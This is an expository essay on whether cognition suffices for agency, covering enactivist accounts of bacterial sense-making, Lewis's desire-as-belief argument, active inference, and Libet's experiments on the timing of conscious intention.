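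In Maturana's sense, the bacterium knows how to find food, because its responses to sugar help keep it alive. But it doesn't know where the food is. According to Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde in *Defining Agency* (2009), it has access only to one quantity that rises and falls over time. It has no notion of its own movement through space. Maturana compared an organism to a pilot who lands in zero visibility by keeping the dials within certain limits. When his friends congratulate him, he replies that he was only watching the dials. Unlike the bacterium, however, a real pilot knows that the dials are about an aeroplane.

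Varela also held that sugar is food only because the bacterium's metabolism can use it to keep going. A chemist can describe the gradient and the beating of the flagella without using the word "food". Varela therefore distinguished an organism's environment, meaning its surroundings as an observer would describe them, from its "world", meaning those surroundings as they affect its survival. He called the difference a "surplus of signification".

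But swimming doesn't always serve metabolism. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly feed on, and that some chemicals it feeds on readily don't attract it. To say that a bacterium is making a mistake when it follows a chemical that barely nourishes it, we need a standard for its conduct that doesn't come from the biologist watching it.

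### Do organisms have purposes?

Maturana and Varela originally denied that there was any such standard. In their joint book, they called living things "purposeless systems". The chemistry in the bacterium at each moment depends only on the state of the cell and its surroundings at that moment. An observer who sees the bacterium both now and later, when it has reached the sugar, may connect the two by saying that it swims in order to feed. "In order to" is a useful abbreviation for people, but it doesn't describe any process in the cell.

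Varela gradually moved away from this position. In 1997 he described a cell as always acting on what it lacks so that its identity can continue, but immediately added that this "so that" implied no purpose. In 2002, a year after his death, a paper by Andreas Weber and Varela argued that organisms do have purposes of their own. It drew on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who had pointed out that an organism, unlike a stone, has to keep acting to continue existing. *Life and mind* (Thompson, 2004), a tribute to Varela, also connects autopoiesis with purpose and with the body as its owner experiences it. Philosophers and biologists in this tradition call themselves enactivists. They use "sense-making" for the way an organism gives its surroundings meaning and value by needing some things and having to avoid others.

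Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, agree with Maturana that the way organisms interact with their surroundings doesn't by itself show that they have purposes, though they don't try to settle which theory is right overall. Both camps accept that an organism's movements affect what it senses and that what it senses affects its movements. Villalobos and Ward compare this loop to a circle, which has no beginning or end and doesn't point anywhere. Organisms may seem directed towards their environment only because the observer is in the environment part of the loop.

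They also compare the bacterium to a candle flame. The flame needs oxygen but not nitrogen, so whether it keeps burning depends on some features of its surroundings and not others. Yet nobody thinks oxygen is valuable to the flame.

The circle comparison shows only that a loop doesn't supply a direction by itself. An enactivist can reply that the two sides of this loop differ, because the bacterium can die and the sugar solution can't. That reply doesn't help with the candle, since a flame can also go out. A flame even maintains itself to some extent, by melting and vaporising the wax it burns. But when oxygen runs low, the flame doesn't respond in a way that would get it more.

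### Di Paolo's argument for adaptivity

Ten years before Villalobos and Ward's paper, the enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that autopoiesis alone can't make anything good or bad for an organism, because it is all-or-nothing. Suppose a bacterium has an energy store *x*, which can be anything from 0 to 100, and it dies when *x* reaches 0. It is alive and its organisation is intact at both 80 and 5. The definition of autopoiesis requires only that *x* > 0, so it gives no sense in which the bacterium is worse off at 5. An observer may predict that it will soon die, but that is a fact about the observer. Robustness doesn't solve the problem either, since a system can survive many shocks without responding to how close it came to dying.

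Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity. An adaptive system can tell changes that move it towards the limit of its survival from changes that move it away, and can act to turn the first into the second. In the example, it responds to whether *x* is falling as well as whether *x* is low, and changes its behaviour until *x* starts to rise. The system itself now treats an *x* of 5 that is falling differently from an *x* of 80 that is steady. Its actions also have a beginning and an end, because it starts responding when it detects the danger and stops when the danger has passed. Adaptivity supplies some of the direction that Villalobos and Ward couldn't find in the loop.

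How well a bacterium fits this description depends on what controls its swimming. A receptor that responds to a chemical the bacterium can't use isn't tracking the bacterium's energy. But *E. coli* also adjusts its swimming to its internal energy level, which is much closer to what Di Paolo meant.

In *Strange (mental) machines* (2025), Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands ask how such a simple organism could evaluate its own condition. If a physical change in the cell does the evaluating, it seems that another change would have to evaluate that one, and so on without end. If an experience does it, the origin of that experience needs explaining. And if the mechanism is blind, they wonder whether any mind is involved.

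The regress resembles Ryle's, and an enactivist can stop it similarly, by denying that an evaluation requires a further evaluation. A mechanism might count as evaluating simply because it detects threats to the system it belongs to and corrects for them. The enactivist must then accept that the mechanism is blind. Low energy is bad for the bacterium in the sense that the bacterium works against it, but it doesn't follow that the bacterium cares about it.

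### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues used these ideas to define agency. They thought that existing definitions relied on words such as "goal" and "action" without explaining them. In their view, an agent has to meet three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings by its own activity, without an observer having to draw the line.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of some of the changes in how it interacts with its environment.
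- **Normativity:** the system regulates these changes according to norms that its own organisation generates, so that it can succeed or fail.

They tested the conditions on five cases:

| | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
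| Kitten kept warm by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides it to food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium is an agent in the interaction described, because the kitten's mother provides the warmth it benefits from.

Asymmetry is the hardest condition to state. It can't require the agent to supply the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor can it require the agent to have more influence than the environment at every moment. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in much the same way once they are in the air. Barandiaran and colleagues deal with this using three equations:

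*dS/dt* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

*dE/dt* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

*S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of the environment. *Q* is the set of conditions that shape their interaction, and *p* is the part of *Q* that the agent can alter. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike, since each affects the other. The third applies only during some interval *T*, when the agent alters the conditions. The diver's leg muscles change whether the ground is holding her up, and after that she falls under gravity. When a gust of wind blows someone off the cliff, that person's muscles don't cause the change.

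The full definition requires a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and helps to sustain at least one other. The network must be one that would run down if isolated, and it must adjust its interaction with its surroundings in ways that help to maintain some of its processes. These might be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits. Living things that regulate their interactions in this way qualify, but because the definition doesn't mention life, other systems could too.

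Smoking damages the smoker's body, but it can still count as agency on this definition because it maintains a habit. But then an addiction generates its own norms, and Frankfurt's unwilling addict is subject to a norm that he rejects, so normativity in this sense is very different from reflective will. Shivering also seems to meet all three conditions, since the body produces it and it helps to keep the body's temperature within safe limits. Yet we don't usually think of shivering as something a person does. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for several levels of agency in one organism, so they could say that the body is the agent here at one level and the person at another. That is reasonable, but it means that they are defining something broader than the intentional action philosophers have usually been interested in.

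They treat "norm" and "goal" as interchangeable in simple cases and reserve desires, intentions and plans for more elaborate agents. Their bacterium doesn't have to choose anything, but it has something like an end of its own, since no designer gave it the norm of staying alive. McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, asks whether agency is a property of certain systems or only something we ascribe to them. Maturana would say we ascribe it. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still holds that agency is real and traces it from the first self-sustaining cells to human autonomy.

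### Is living the same as cognising?

One complaint about Maturana's claim is that it makes "cognition" too broad to be useful. If everything an organism does to stay alive is cognition, then calling a bacterium's swimming cognitive adds nothing to saying that the bacterium is alive. Maturana's defenders can reply that a broad concept may still lead to good research. Lyon (2004) describes Maturana's theory as the first systematic explanation of cognition since Aristotle to rely only on biological principles, and suggests that cognitive science might have turned sooner to the role of action and the body if the theory had been more influential. This is a good reason to study bacteria alongside animals, but it doesn't show that life and cognition are the same.

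Some sympathetic critics separated autopoiesis from cognition. Bourgine and Stewart (2004) proposed that a system is cognitive if and only if its sensory inputs trigger actions in a specific way, "so as to satisfy a viability constraint". On this definition, as Bourgine (2010) notes, a system can be autopoietic without being cognitive, or the reverse. The loop in the 1974 simulation may be an example of something that repairs itself without sensing anything or acting on its surroundings. Damiano and Luisi, in *Towards an autopoietic redefinition of life*, instead included cognition in the definition of life. They describe life as self-production that is also "a process of cognitive coupling with the environment", and they think this was already implicit in the original definition.

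It would be easier to choose between these proposals if there were an agreed mark of the cognitive, a set of conditions that all cases of cognition meet and nothing else does. Facchin, in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, argues that nobody can supply one at present. Cognitive scientists work in several competing traditions, which treat cognition as the manipulation of symbols, the activity of neural networks, the behaviour of a dynamical system that may include the body, or a kind of prediction. Each tradition has produced real results and suggests a different mark, so there is no neutral reason to prefer one. Intuition doesn't settle the matter either, because it can group different things together, as when people thought jade was a single substance and it turned out to be two minerals.

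If Facchin is right, neither Maturana nor his critics can settle whether bacteria cognise by appealing to what cognition really is. The disagreement matters less if we ask about specific capacities. Biologists on both sides can accept that a bacterium compares the present concentration of sugar with that of the recent past, and that it doesn't plan a route. They disagree about whether to call the comparison "cognition", and settling that wouldn't tell us whether the bacterium wants anything.

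### What follows for machines

Even if all living things cognise, non-living things might too. Maturana and Varela had no objection to artificial life. They called organisms machines and dismissed the idea that people could never build one as prejudice. But they also held that any physical autopoietic system is alive, so a machine of that kind wouldn't be an example of non-living cognition.

Bourgine and Stewart's definition appears to include much simpler machines. A robot vacuum cleaner senses that its battery is low and returns to its charger. Whether this counts as cognition depends on what a viability constraint is. If it is any limit the machine must stay within, the vacuum cleaner satisfies one, and so does a trip agent that keeps to a $400 budget. If it must be a condition of the system's own existence, neither system qualifies. A vacuum cleaner with a flat battery is still intact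 and will run again once recharged, whereas a bacterium that has starved to death can't be revived. Since 2019 some biologists have used this contrast to argue that present AI systems aren't agents.

Giving the machine a body may not be enough to change the answer. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) point out that researchers use "embodied" for very different claims. Some mean only that a body reduces the computation a brain needs to do, and a robot's body could do that too. Enactivists mean a body that has to keep regulating itself to stay alive.

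Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues expect at least some of the mechanisms behind intelligence to exist outside living things. They call these mechanisms "protocognitive" and reserve "cognitive" for what organisms do with them. They also argue that we can describe any consistent response by an organism as a computation. That seems right, but it doesn't show that a computer carrying out the same computation has anything at stake. Varela thought that simulations could help us understand life but couldn't recreate it.

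### Volition under another name

Maturana's theory has no separate place for volition. In his account, organisms have no purposes, and he explains their behaviour without separating what they take to be the case from what they want. A bacterium may not have separate states of these two kinds. The same receptor signal indicates that sugar is increasing and makes the bacterium keep swimming. In 1995 the philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that simple creatures have states that do both jobs at once, and that distinct beliefs and desires developed later. If so, the question of whether agency needs a will as well as cognition may not arise for bacteria, because the two are not separate in them.

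Enactivist accounts of cognition include something like wanting. Enactivists often speak of an organism's "concern" for its own existence, and sense-making includes treating some things as good and others as bad. When they say that cognition is enough for agency, they mean cognition that already includes a push towards some outcomes. Their view is therefore compatible with the claim that agency needs wanting, and conflicts only with the claim that wanting is separate from cognition. It does not support the idea that taking in and processing information would be enough without any such concern.

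A concern for staying alive probably can't explain everything that organisms do, either. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because its barbed sting tears out of its body. Maturana regarded a bee colony as a self-maintaining system made up of smaller ones, so his successors could say that the sting serves the colony. But then the norm belongs to the colony, and the bee would be acting for an end the colony had given it, much as the trip agent acts for an end it was given when it buys a ticket to New York.

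## Can wanting be rewritten as believing? Decision theory and active inference since 1988

Unlike bacteria, people seem to have separate beliefs and desires, but their desires may be a special kind of belief. Philosophers have tested that idea since 1988 with the mathematics of decision theory, and neuroscientists have described preferences as a kind of prediction. Both projects concern wanting, not the more demanding kinds of volition. If either works, a machine with the right beliefs or predictions would want things without needing anything else.

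### Same probabilities, different choices

Decision theory describes a choice using probabilities, for how likely each outcome is, and utilities, for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

The sum runs over every possible outcome *o*. *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does *a*, and *u*(*o*) is its utility. A rational agent takes the action with the highest total.

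Suppose Ada and Beth both want to reach New York by Thursday evening. They agree that a $310 flight has an 80% chance of arriving on time and a $390 flight has a 98% chance. Ada has a job interview, so arriving on time is worth $1,000 to her and arriving late is worth nothing. Beth is visiting a friend. Arriving on time is worth $1,000 to her too, but arriving late is still worth $900.

| | $310 flight | $390 flight |
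|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.80 × 1,000 − 310 = 490 | 0.98 × 1,000 − 390 = 590 |
| Beth | 0.80 × 1,000 + 0.20 × 900 − 310 = 670 | 0.98 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 900 − 390 = 608 |

Ada should pay the higher fare and Beth shouldn't, although they agree about the flights. So probabilities of outcomes don't determine a choice by themselves.

This doesn't prove that wanting is separate from believing. Williams (2010) points out in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that the theory describes a belief role and a desire role without settling what kind of mental state plays each one. Ada's figure of 1,000 might represent how good she believes it would be to arrive on time. In that case, the two women have different beliefs about how good arriving on time would be, but the same beliefs about flights.

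### Lewis's proof

The philosopher David Lewis thought this alternative failed. *Desire as belief* (Lewis, 1999), which first appeared in 1988, defends the Humean view that only desires move us. It starts with an opponent's example. A philosophy department has to hire either Neiss, your affable and fair-minded old friend, or Meane, who is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good. Lewis replies that you also desire to hire the best candidate. This desire is "cold", without any enthusiasm, but the Humean view allows cold desires to move us as well as warm ones.

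That reply won't convince someone who thinks the cold state is a belief, so Lewis also turned the opponent's view into an equation. Let *A*° (pronounced "A halo") be the proposition that *A* is good. *C*(*X*) is a person's credence in *X*, meaning her degree of belief from 0 to 1, and *V*(*A*) is how much she wants *A*, on the same scale. The desire-as-belief thesis is that, for every proposition and every rational person,

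*V*(*A*) = *C*(*A*°)

If you are 70% sure that it would be good for Meane to get the job, you should want him to get it to degree 0.7.

Lewis took his measure of *V* from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, who treated the value of *A* as an average over the ways *A* could be true:

*V*(*A*) = Σ *C*(*w* | *A*) × *u*(*w*)

Here *w* is a possible world, or complete way things could be. In 1996 Lewis gave a simpler version of his proof:

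1. Learning that *A* is true doesn't change *V*(*A*). The average already includes only worlds where *A* is true, so ruling out the other worlds makes no difference. Philosophers call this invariance.
2. Before the person learns *A*, the thesis sets *V*(*A*) equal to *C*(*A*°). After she learns it, the thesis sets *V*(*A*) equal to *C*(*A*° | *A*), which is her new credence that *A* is good.
3. Since *V*(*A*) hasn't changed, *C*(*A*° | *A*) = *C*(*A*°). In other words, *A* and *A*° have to be independent, for every rational credence function.
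4. Ordinary updating on evidence can destroy this independence.

Suppose you have a credence of 0.5 in *A* and 0.4 in *A*°, and the two are independent. Then you learn that at least one of them is true. You rule out the case where both are false, and scale up the remaining credences so that they add up to 1:

| | Before | After learning "*A* or *A*°" |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Only *A* true | 0.30 | 0.43 |
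| Only *A*° true | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Neither true | 0.30 | 0 |

Your credence in *A*° has risen from 0.4 to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. But your credence in *A*° given *A* is still 0.4. By the thesis, you now want *A* to degree 0.57 but would want it only to degree 0.4 if you learned that *A* was true, which contradicts invariance.

Lewis concluded that the thesis was false, because the alternative was to give up the standard rules for learning from evidence. Weakening the equation doesn't help much. Hájek and Pettit note in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) that the gap between the two credences can be large, so the proof also works against the claim that desire is nearly equal, or proportional, to belief in goodness.

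### Which premise should go?

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, gave up the original equation. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, presents Price's version as *V*(*A*) = *C*(*A*° | *A*), which means that how much you want *A* equals your credence that *A* is good given that *A* is true. In the example, this value is 0.4 both before and after the evidence, so the conflict disappears.

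Lewis answered that this amounts to wanting *A* to the extent that *A* makes it likely that something objectively good happens. He called it "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form", since every rational person would then have the same ultimate aim. Campbell thinks a defender can avoid this by letting each person have a different standard of goodness. That is consistent, but the view then does less to reduce wanting to believing. If Ada and Beth have all the same credences but different standards of goodness, something has to explain why each has the standard she does, and the obvious explanation is that they care about different things.

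Campbell also argues that Lewis's proof begs the question. He shows that if the thesis is true, your credence in *A*° must equal your credence that a good state of affairs obtains given *A*. The two propositions then can't overlap freely in the way the table assumes. But Lewis had argued in 1976 that, in general, no proposition's probability can always match a conditional probability. Campbell replies that this earlier result is controversial, and that relying on it would be a different argument.

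A single agent might still satisfy the equation at a particular time, but he would need some odd beliefs. Schwarz, in *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief*, imagines Frederic, whose only desire is that things be as they ought to be. Suppose there are two ways for everything to be as it ought to be, one in which Frederic visits his uncle and one in which he visits his aunt. Let *A* be the proposition that the uncle version is actual. Given *A*, everything is as it ought to be, so the equation requires Frederic to be certain that *A* ought to be true. But if *A* is false, the aunt version might be actual, so he must also give some credence to the claim that *A* ought to be false. He therefore has to believe that moral dilemmas are possible, and Schwarz finds it odd that merely wanting what ought to be should force this belief on him.

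Hájek and Pettit reject a different assumption, that *A*° is the same proposition throughout. Suppose "it is good that Meane gets the job" means "I approve of Meane getting the job". The sentence's meaning then depends on who is thinking it and when, so 0.57 and 0.4 needn't be credences in the same proposition. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, because one can nearly always find some proposition with the right probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that the reply still succeeds, even if it is easy.

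But this does little to help anyone who hopes to reduce wanting to believing. If "good" means "I approve", the belief matches the desire because it is a belief about the desire, which must already exist. Hájek and Pettit's discussion of "right" is more helpful. Many philosophers think the right option is the one with the most expected goodness according to the agent's own credences. What is right then varies with her beliefs without being a fact about her approval.

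Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, object to the kind of evidence Lewis relies on. "*A* or *A*°" mixes a fact with a value, as if a colleague had told you that either Meane got the job or it would be good if he did. They split each possible world into a factual state and an evaluative state, and set the credence in the whole world equal to the product of the credences in the two parts:

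*P*(fact, value) = *P*(fact) × *P*(value)

With credences like these, learning a fact never changes a belief about value, so *A* and *A*° stay independent after any purely factual evidence. If someone thinks that facts and values are correlated, Bradley and List would give up invariance instead. They imagine judging people's athleticism by a decathlon. A person who expects to jump well and sprint badly may hope that jumping counts for more. If she learns that she will sprint well, she may instead hope that sprinting counts for more.

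Keeping facts and values apart has a drawback. If no fact can change Ada's credence that flying to New York is good, then learning that the interview has moved to Boston can't make her want the flight any less. This may be why Bradley and List think the thesis is least objectionable when we apply it only to complete specifications of the facts, though people rarely want anything so specific.

Byrne and Hájek suggested in 1997 that the problem comes from Jeffrey's measure of value, which values *A* as news, whereas causal decision theory values *A* by what would happen if it came about. On the causal measure, learning *A* can change how much one should want it, which blocks the first step of the proof. Williams shows that some standard versions of causal decision theory still lead to the contradiction, at least for agents who know the objective chances. He prefers to reply that there are some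 propositions a rational agent could not learn and update on, which is close to Bradley and List's reply.

### Goodness comes in degrees

Richard Bradley returned to the topic with H. Orri Stefánsson in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), which argues that Jeffrey's own theory is inconsistent with invariance. Jeffrey measured a proposition's value by how welcome the news of it would be, and a proposition you already believe isn't news to you. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, hearing that you will won't excite you much. So as a proposition becomes more probable, its value approaches the neutral point, which is the value of a trivial truth. Lewis kept the values of complete worlds fixed and didn't reset the neutral point, so invariance partly depends on where the zero is set.

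But Bradley and Stefánsson also think the simple thesis is false. If two equally dear friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat, you are at least 90% sure that saving Ann would be good, so by the thesis you want her saved to degree at least 0.9. Saving both would be about twice as desirable, which would require a credence of about 1.8 that saving both is good, but no credence can be higher than 1. It would be absurd for a defender to reply that you should be less than 50% sure that saving Ann is good, and with six friends in the water you could be only about one-sixth sure.

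This objection shows that being sure a thing is good differs from thinking it very good, and it doesn't depend on updating. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that a rational person wants things in proportion to their expected goodness. For example, if Ada thinks the job is equally likely to be good to degree 4 or degree 10, she should want it to degree 7. Broome argued that this view is consistent with decision theory and that both Humeans and their opponents should accept it. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, later proved that Broome's thesis is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases, so anyone who accepts it must reject at least one of them.

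Even if some version of the equation holds, it would show only that a rational person's wants match her beliefs about value, not that those wants are beliefs. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that many Humeans could accept such a match as a requirement of rationality, without thinking that any belief is a desire. A match also doesn't show which state is more basic. Expressivists, who think that calling something good expresses a desire for it, would use the same equation to explain the belief in terms of the desire.

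Suppose the trip agent's programmer replaces the instruction "get her to New York by Thursday" with "it would be good if she were in New York by Thursday". The agent may well buy the same ticket. Its goal now looks like a belief, but the new sentence leads to a purchase only because the rest of the system tends to bring about whatever is stored in its memory as good, and a Humean can reasonably call that tendency wanting.

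### Active inference

Active inference, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, treats perception and action as two ways of making predictions and observations match. The agent has a generative model, a set of probabilities for how hidden states of the world cause observations and how actions change those states. A mouse in a maze, for example, can't see which arm contains food, but it can work out the location from smells and past visits. If its observations don't match its predictions, it can revise its estimate of the hidden state or move so that later observations match better. Free energy is a measure of the mismatch. According to the wider free energy principle, organisms stay alive by keeping free energy low.

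To plan ahead, the agent compares the free energy it expects from each possible action. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) and *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) describe the usual way of splitting this quantity into two terms:

*G*(*a*) = −Σ *q*(*o* | *a*) ln *p̃*(*o*) − *I*(*a*)

The agent picks the action with the lowest *G*. *q*(*o* | *a*) is its prediction of what it will observe if it does *a*. *I*(*a*) is its expected information gain, or how much it expects the observations to change its beliefs about hidden states. *p̃*(*o*) represents its preferences as if they were expectations, so an observation the agent likes gets a high probability.

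Suppose the mouse "expects" food with probability 0.9 and no food with probability 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.1 and −2.3. From experience, the mouse predicts food 80% of the time in the left arm and 20% of the time in the right, and it has nothing more to learn about either. *G* is then 0.54 for the left arm and 1.86 for the right, so the mouse goes left. If we swap the preferences, so that food gets 0.1 and no food gets 0.9, the values of *G* swap too and the mouse goes right. Its model of the maze hasn't changed, and it still correctly predicts that there is usually food on the left.

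The difference of 2.2 therefore works like a difference in utility. For any finite list of outcomes, we can turn utilities into preferences of this kind by setting *p̃*(*o*) proportional to *e*<sup>*u*(*o*)</sup>. Taking the logarithm gives back the original utilities minus a constant, which affects every action equally.

Unlike ordinary expected utility, *G* has a separate term for information. Settling a fifty-fifty question lowers *G* by ln 2, or about 0.69. For the original mouse, this lowers *G* as much as raising the chance of food by 32 percentage points, so it may explore before it eats. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) includes a short proof that when an agent prefers all outcomes equally, the preference term is the same for every action, and only the information term guides the choice.

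Such an agent still has something like wants, since it acts as if it were curious. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) rewrites the information-seeking part of planning as extra prior expectations, and interprets one of them as a preference for keeping several future states open. Forming an intention in Bratman's sense does almost the reverse, because it closes options off.

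### Has wanting been reduced or only relabelled?

People who work on active inference disagree about whether it keeps desire distinct from belief. In *Beyond desire* (2020), the philosopher Andy Clark argues that a single construct plays the role of both. He describes desires as webs of prior "beliefs", some of which can bring about actions. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) agree that predictive processing, the broader theory of the brain as a prediction machine, is anti-Humean, because it explains action by probabilistic beliefs without referring to desires. But *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on assessing agency in AI systems, concludes that active inference explicitly preserves the Humean division between beliefs about how things are and preferences about how they should be.

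The mathematics supports the second reading. The mouse's 0.9 expectation of food isn't an expectation in the ordinary sense. If the food runs out for a month, the mouse should lower its predicted chance of finding any, perhaps to 0.05. If the 0.9 also fell to 0.05, the mouse would prefer to go hungry. The model needs one number that changes with the evidence and another that stays fixed and guides action, which is roughly how direction of fit distinguishes belief from desire. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* uses the tilde in *p̃* to avoid confusing the two.

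Clark's view is more plausible as an account of how brains work. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain may predict the sensations of her hand arriving there and then move the hand until the prediction comes true. If perception and action both rely on such predictions, then beliefs and desires both consist of predictions, a discovery that would rule out a separate organ of the will. But the brain would still revise some predictions to fit the world and act to make others come true, and these are different jobs. Someone who defines wanting by its job can accept everything Clark describes and still conclude that the brain has wants.

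*Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) defends the change of vocabulary on the grounds that rewards in reinforcement learning belong to outcomes, whereas preferences belong to the agent's beliefs. This distinction concerns where the modeller puts the numbers that specify what the agent favours, and doesn't show that the agent could do without them.

Pessimists are a useful test of the theory. A passenger who is sure she will miss her connection still runs for it. The theory can describe her as predicting success at 0.05 and preferring it at 0.9, but with only one of those numbers, her running would be hard to explain. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) object more generally to the principle of minimising mismatch. They grant that it could unify cognitive science with the other natural sciences, but they think it leaves key elements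 of cognition and behaviour unexplained.

### The dark room

If organisms only wanted to avoid surprise, they could stay in a dark, quiet room, where nothing unexpected would happen to them until they starved. Critics have long raised this dark-room problem against Friston's theory, and he replied in 2012 with Clark and Christopher Thornton that a dark room is surprising for some creatures. A mouse's model includes the expectation that it will be fed, warm and moving about, so starving in the dark is very surprising relative to that model.

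The reply works in the example above. If the chance of food in the dark room is 1%, *G* is 2.28 there, compared with 0.54 in the left arm, so the mouse leaves. Curiosity could also make it leave if there is something to learn elsewhere. But if the mouse already knows the whole maze, it leaves only because we gave food a probability of 0.9, and it would stay if the preferences were reversed. The solution to the dark-room problem is therefore to add preferences, which suggests that accurate prediction isn't enough to make an agent behave like a normal animal.

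This also makes the theory hard to test. If a mouse leaves the room, we can say that it expects food, and if it stays, we can say that it expects darkness. *Active Inference* attributes an agent's strange behaviour to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or a wrong model, never to its decision mechanism, which always minimises expected free energy. Austin's dinner guest would then count as preferring the second portion, so this theory has the same trouble with him as Davidson's. To avoid circularity, we need evidence for the preferences that doesn't come from the behaviour being explained, such as how long the mouse has gone without food.

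### Where the preferences come from

A mouse's preferences come from natural selection, because mice that were indifferent to starving left fewer descendants. An engineer usually chooses a machine's preferences, *p̃*. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* mentions agents that learn their preferences, including from simulations of an expert, but agents that learn to want what an expert wants still start from the expert's ends.

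Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, ask how engineers could build agents that are the source of their own values, needs and goals. They connect this with an old difficulty in AI. Anything a system knows might be relevant to what it should do next, but it can't search all of it to find out which parts are relevant. Organisms seem to avoid the difficulty because their needs make some things matter to them from the start.

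The fact that active inference can describe a system doesn't show that the system has such needs or wants anything. Kiverstein and colleagues note that when two swinging pendulums synchronise, active inference can describe them as if each were inferring the other's state. They call this "mere" active inference, because the pendulums can't actively change their relation to their surroundings. They contrast it with "adaptive" active inference, in which a system selects actions by the free energy it expects from them. Their example is a simulated bacterium that learned to swim towards nutrients.

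The simulated bacterium does not settle the matter either, because although it picks actions flexibly, nothing happens to the program if it fails to find food. Kiverstein and colleagues propose using active inference to model patterns of perception and movement that sustain themselves, much as habits do, so that a robot could have norms of its own without a metabolism. They accept that this proposal faces two objections. Some critics argue that the mathematics applies only when a system and its environment influence each other symmetrically, which would exclude the asymmetry that Barandiaran and colleagues require of agents. Others argue that organisms are products of an unpredictable history, while a system that keeps returning to the same steady state retains no trace of its past. Kiverstein and colleagues hope to answer the second objection with systems that never quite settle into any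 one state, but in 2022 they knew of no formal model that did this.

In *What Drives the Brain?* (2025), Chollat-Namy and Montévil develop the point about history using the example of psychedelic drugs. These drugs make brain activity more disordered, yet this disorder can reorganise how a person thinks. They argue that the free energy principle can't account for such changes, because it treats cognition as optimisation within a space of possibilities that the theorist has fixed in advance. They propose that disorder can help an organism reorganise itself in ways nobody could have listed beforehand.

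The same worry applies to wants. *p̃* assigns probabilities to a list of outcomes, but people come to want things that weren't on any list they had. For example, a child who didn't know cellos existed might hear one and ask for lessons. A modeller can add cello lessons to the list afterwards, but the model didn't produce the new want. The child had no beliefs about cellos before then either, so if the theory can't explain new wants, it can't explain new concepts, and that limits its account of cognition as much as its account of the will.

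## Knowing without willing, and acting with little cognition: humans and animals since 1983

A stroke or a missing gene can damage wanting, however a theory of the brain defines it, and researchers can then see which abilities remain. If a person or an animal can lose the motivation to act while still perceiving, remembering and reasoning, then those abilities alone don't make an agent. Weakness of will is a mild and temporary form of this loss, but some patients and laboratory animals show a much more severe one. Other researchers have studied the reverse case, in which systems with hardly any cognition behave in ways that look like choice.

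Scientists who study volition often study different things under that name. Haggard (2019), in *The Neurocognitive Bases of Human Volition*, lists six features that people associate with voluntary action: it leads to movement, has no external trigger, responds to reasons, aims at a goal, is spontaneous and involves consciousness. These features don't always occur together. Voting, for example, is highly voluntary, but it depends on many outside influences and is rarely spontaneous. Haggard thinks that no single feature is necessary, though several together may be enough.

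Aiming at a goal involves wanting, while starting a movement is part of carrying out an action. Experimenters have mostly studied how people start movements, and Haggard notes that few of their experiments give people a clear reason to act. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, adds that experimenters have neglected the experience of making a decision, which can happen without movement. Hardly any of this research concerns self-determination or reflective will.

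### Brain activity before a felt decision

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke found that a slow negative voltage builds up over the top of the head before people make a movement at a moment they choose. They named this voltage the readiness potential, and it often begins a second or more before the movement. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked whether the feeling of deciding to move begins equally early.

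Their volunteers were students, who watched a spot of light go round a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. After one full turn, the students flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge. The readiness potential is too faint to see in a single movement, so the researchers averaged the recordings from 40 movements at a time. To check how accurately the students could read the clock, the researchers also asked them to time a weak pulse to the skin.

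In all five students whose data Libet and colleagues used, the brain activity called the readiness potential began before the felt urge to act. When a student reported no planning, the gap averaged about 350 milliseconds and was never less than about 150. With some planning, it averaged about 800 milliseconds. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can start a voluntary act before the person is aware of having decided on it.

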